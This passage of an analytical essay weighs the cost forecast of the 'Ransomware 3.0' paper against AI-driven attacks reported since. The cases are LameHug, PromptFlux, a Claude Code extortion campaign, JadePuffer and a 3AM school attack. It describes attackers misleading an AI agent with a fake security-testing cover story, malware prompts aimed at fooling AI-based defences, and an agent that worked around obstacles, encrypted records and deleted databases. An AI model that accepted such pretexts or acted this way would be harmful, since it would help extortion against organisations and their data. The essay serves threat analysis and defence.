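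Cherepanov's judgement that PromptLock posed no serious threat is better evidence about the uploaded files, because he had examined their code. But he was assessing a version that probably could not reach its model, and the interview does not describe a full attack with a working model. The NYU team had run such attacks dozens of times, and its laboratory results are much better evidence of the prototype's abilities than ESET's uncertainty about who wrote it.

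## The cost argument and the attacks seen since

Raz and colleagues also argue that their design would change the economics of ransomware. Attacks reported up to November 2026 give some evidence for judging this forecast.

### The argument

Raz and colleagues write that a conventional ransomware campaign needs a team of operators, custom malware and reliable servers. Their prototype needs one ordinary server running a modest open-weight model, which reduces the starting cost to hardware or cloud credits. A complete run uses about 23,000 tokens, the fragments of text that providers charge for. They put the cost of a run at about $0.70 with OpenAI's GPT-5 and nearly nothing with a smaller open-weight model.

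"Ransomware 3.0" concludes that gangs could profit from victims who are now too small to justify the staff time, because one orchestrator could run thousands of attacks and tailor each ransom note to make payment more likely. It also concludes that people with no experience of writing malware could run their own campaigns.

### Checking the sum

A price of $0.70 for 23,000 tokens is about $30 per million. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* lists August 2025 prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, a run would have cost between 3 cents, if every token were input, and 23 cents, if every token were output. The paper's figure is at least three times too high, and the paper shows no calculation that would explain the difference. The correct price would strengthen the paper's cost argument, since it makes the attack cheaper.

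The GPT-5 price is also hypothetical, because the team tested only open-weight models. These have no per-token fee but still need hardware. The larger model needed two data-centre GPUs, which is more than "modest" suggests, and the smaller one usually got the encryption wrong.

An attack on a real computer would use more tokens, because the steps that read the whole list of files used the most, and the test machines held only 200 to 500 files. At roughly 20 tokens per file, a list of 50,000 files would come to a million tokens, or $1.25 each time GPT-5 read it. The team's models could process only 8,192 tokens at once, so the orchestrator would also have to split up the list. Even so, the bill would be a few dollars.

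### What the sum leaves out

The model's fee is probably one of the smallest costs in a ransomware attack. The estimate leaves out the cost of breaking in, running servers for stolen files, negotiating, laundering the payment and making attempts that fail. The prototype does not do most of this work, although Raz and colleagues suggest that someone could add a negotiation module.

These omissions matter most for attacks on small victims. If a victim has a one in twenty chance of paying $1,000, the attack is worth $50 on average. A model fee of 23 cents hardly affects that, but an hour of haggling or the price of a stolen password could use up the profit. The claim about small victims therefore depends on automating the parts the team left out.

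The comparison with custom malware is also too favourable to the new design. Criminals can already rent ransomware, as the paper's history explains, or buy it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a seller who offered ransomware for $400 to $1,200. A conventional program also costs almost nothing to run again. Any large saving would have to come mainly from reducing the labour of the intrusion, rather than the cost of the code that encrypts the files.

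Raz and colleagues write that average payouts exceeded $2 million by 2025, citing the blog of a security vendor, DeepStrike. The blog is a weak source for an important number. A few very large payments can also raise an average, so the figure is a poor guide to what a small business would pay. The researchers use it to show that gangs prefer large targets, and their argument about costs doesn't depend on the exact amount.

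### Malware that carries its own prompts

The most direct test of the design is its use in real attacks. Before the NYU paper came out, at least one group had already put prompts inside malware and used a model to write code during an attack.

*APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (July 2025), a notice from Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described a program called LameHug. The attackers emailed it to government bodies from a compromised account, posing as a ministry representative. LameHug collected information about the machine, searched three common folders for documents and sent them out. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Russia's special services control.

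LameHug sent written descriptions of these tasks to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model hosted on Hugging Face, and ran the commands it returned. According to MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of attack techniques, some of the attachments were disguised as AI applications. Raz and colleagues outlined a similar way into a victim's machine but did not test it.

The case confirms that attackers would use the basic design, but it does little to support the economic argument. LameHug was a spying tool that neither encrypted files nor demanded a ransom. Its developers had already chosen the folders to search, and the model only turned their description into Windows commands, which a short conventional script could have contained. The program also ran the commands without checking whether they worked, so it lacked the feedback loop of the NYU prototype.

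Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described LameHug, which Google calls PromptSteal, as the first malware the group had seen query a language model in live operations. Google thinks the attackers used stolen access tokens, in which case they paid nothing for the model.

In the same report, Google lists five malware families with new AI features and says that attackers had begun a "new operational phase", but it classes two of the five, PromptLock and PromptFlux, as experimental. PromptFlux prompts Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's code to avoid antivirus software, but its author had switched off the self-updating function, and Google judged it unable to compromise a device. Google described PromptFlux as being in a "development or testing phase". Martin Kraemer of KnowBe4 attributed almost the same words about PromptLock to Google and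 may have confused the two.

Besides LameHug, Google had seen two of the families in real use. FruitShell contains prompts meant to get past AI-based security tools. QuietVault, which steals passwords and access tokens, uses AI tools already installed on the victim's machine to look for more secrets. This resembles the NYU team's suggestion that malware could find and use a model the victim already has.

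### How much of it reaches real computers

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) gives the best-known count of such malware. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 of them on its customers' machines. Most of the rest were research prototypes, files that companies submitted to test their defences, or ordinary malware with an AI product's name attached.

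The count is weak evidence about malware like PromptLock. The report's data from customers' machines ends in June 2025, before anyone had reported LameHug or PromptLock. Seven of the 12 samples were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that researchers think a model helped to write. Another was a fake recipe application. Unit 42 does not describe any of the 12 as querying a model while running.

The 3% figure is also a share of samples, not attacks. The recipe application alone appeared at more than 50 organisations, though Palo Alto's software blocked it. A count of files would miss attacks in which the model runs elsewhere and sends commands to the victim's machine, as in the most serious cases since.

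### Agents that run the attack from outside

In these cases, the attacker used an AI agent, a program that lets a model take a series of actions and respond to the results. The agent worked from outside the victim's network, whereas PromptLock and LameHug carried their prompts onto the victim's machine.

| Attack | What people decided | What the model decided | The victims' files |
|---|---|---|---|
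| LameHug, 2025 | The targets and the files to look for | The wording of the commands | Copied |
| Claude Code extortion, 2025 | The aim and preferred methods | How to break in, what to steal and how much to demand | Copied, not encrypted |
| JadePuffer's first attack, June 2026 | The victim and the attack servers | The steps of the intrusion and the corrections | Encrypted or deleted, with no usable key |
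| 3AM attack on schools, 2026 | Probably each new task | Probably the retries | Recovery unclear |

Anthropic has the strongest evidence of what a model did, because the attacker used its programming agent, Claude Code. In about a month, one criminal used it against at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The attacker gave the agent a guide to preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses and collected passwords, and it disguised tools to get past Windows Defender. It also analysed stolen financial records to set the ransom demands, which ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

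This case supports the forecast that one person with a model could do a team's work, and that a model could tailor extortion to the victim. It also weakens the NYU team's assumption that commercial providers would keep such attackers out, because Anthropic banned the accounts only after the attacker had used them against many organisations.

The cloud security company Sysdig gave the name JadePuffer to the operator of a later attack. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, described the attack as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from end to end. The agent broke into a server through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It searched that server for passwords and keys, then attacked a separate database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then deleted whole databases.

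Clark infers the model's role from the attacker's code. The agent sent more than 600 separate pieces of code, many with comments explaining their purpose. When a login failed, the agent produced a correct fix of several steps 31 seconds later. It also responded to text planted on the target, which an ordinary scanner would not have understood.

The "end to end" attack still relied a good deal on a human operator. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark said that a person had set up the operation, provided the servers and chosen the victim. The operator had probably also supplied the administrator's password that the agent used to log in to the database, because the agent had not found it during the attack. But the agent did break into the first server and move to another, neither of which the NYU prototype did.

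The evidence is weaker in the 3AM case. *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu's November 2026 report for the security company Bitdefender, describes an attack on a group of UK schools by an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware gang. The attacker worked mainly with tools built into Windows. After a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the change was a single word or a complete rewrite. Moving to a new task took minutes. Baciu concludes that a person was probably choosing the tasks while a model handled the retries.

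That is a reasonable interpretation of the timing, but Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's computer, so it could not identify the model or rule out that a person was copying commands and results back and forth.

The move to outside agents weakens some of the defences against PromptLock's design. Searching files for embedded prompts would find nothing in these attacks, and blocking a company's own connections to AI services would not help much, since the agent can connect to the model from the attacker's side. Monitoring sensitive files and planting decoys would still be useful, because the agent has to access the victim's data.

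### Lost keys and a return to fixed code

JadePuffer's first victim could not have recovered the encrypted records by paying. The agent's code generated a random key and displayed it once, but never saved it or sent it to the operator. The agent wrote in its comments that it had backed up the databases before deleting them, but Clark found no evidence of this.

The NYU team had avoided this mistake by leaving key handling to the orchestrator. JadePuffer soon adopted a similar arrangement. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), a report from later in July, describes the operator returning to the same Langflow server with ENCFORGE, a conventional, ready-made encryption program. ENCFORGE encrypts each run's key with a public key stored in the program, so a victim who paid could in principle recover the files if the attacker kept the matching private key and cooperated.

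The agent still improvised. When its first attempt to download ENCFORGE failed, it wrote a series of scripts within six minutes to get around the obstacle. But the program that encrypts the files now had fixed code and could not contact a model or anything else on a network. This departs from the central idea of Ransomware 3.0.

The operator gave up little by using fixed code. Common threat-intelligence tools did not recognise ENCFORGE when Sysdig examined it, so a new conventional program could get past file checks without changing on every run. A tested encryption program is also more dependable than one a model writes during the attack. If other criminals make the same choice, models will mostly replace the people who direct intrusions, and the payload will remain ordinary software.

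### How much skill an attacker still needs

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry attack, was sceptical of the argument that AI lowers the barrier to making malware in an April 2026 interview with his employer, the security company Expel. *AI malware* (Scholes, 2026) reports that he tried to get malware from a model as a beginner would. "You tend to get malware that just doesn't work", he said. A moderately skilled user got working code, but it relied on common techniques, which security software is most likely to catch. For an expert, AI saved time but produced nothing new.

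Hutchins also pointed out that security products largely moved from matching code to monitoring behaviour years ago, so malware that keeps rewriting itself is less of a threat than it sounds. This is a good objection to the NYU team's emphasis on changing code. According to Expel, AI lets more people carry out ordinary attacks but does not improve the best ones.

Hutchins's test of the beginner's position has limits, since an expert imitating a beginner may give up sooner than a criminal with weeks to spend. Anthropic's report describes a counterexample, a ransomware seller who seemed unable to write encryption code or solve technical problems without Claude, yet was selling ransomware that Anthropic considered capable. Hutchins also said that autonomous attacks would require someone to build a system for them and that models could not truly reason. About ten weeks later, JadePuffer's agent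 was diagnosing its own errors during a real intrusion.

Hutchins's colleague Aaron Walton thought JadePuffer's operator looked like an amateur. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), he cites the lost key and the lack of the operator's own Bitcoin address in the ransom note. The second point is uncertain because the address in the note, a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin. Clark could not tell whether it belonged to the operator.

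Walton meant this to reassure, but it also supports Raz and colleagues. If the operator was unskilled, a model enabled them to break in, move to a second server and destroy a company's data. The operator may have had trouble getting paid. Models seem to have done more to help unskilled attackers cause damage than to help them run a profitable extortion business.

### Small victims and large numbers

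The evidence is weakest for the claim that cheap attacks would lead to many smaller victims. The Claude Code attacker reached 17 organisations quickly, but demanded at least $75,000, which suggests the targets already had money worth pursuing. When Sysdig first reported on JadePuffer, it had seen no other victims. Labels in the later attack suggest that the operator was tracking several targets, but do not show how many.

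JadePuffer's attack also used far more tokens than the NYU estimate allows. At only 100 tokens each, its 600 pieces of code would total 60,000 tokens, not counting anything the model read. Even so, a hundred times the NYU team's 23,000 tokens would have cost no more than $23 at GPT-5's original prices, and Clark notes that an attacker using stolen access to a model would pay almost nothing. The estimate was wrong in its details, but its conclusion that the model is cheap to use holds up well.

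The 3AM attack comes closest to showing how cheap labour could make smaller victims worth attacking. After breaking into one school's network, the attacker linked it to the separate networks of other schools, a repetitive job in which one wrong setting stops everything. Baciu thinks a model is well suited to this work because it can read each error and try again. But criminals attacked schools long before they had models to help, and one case cannot show whether the model made these schools worth attacking or only saved the attacker time.
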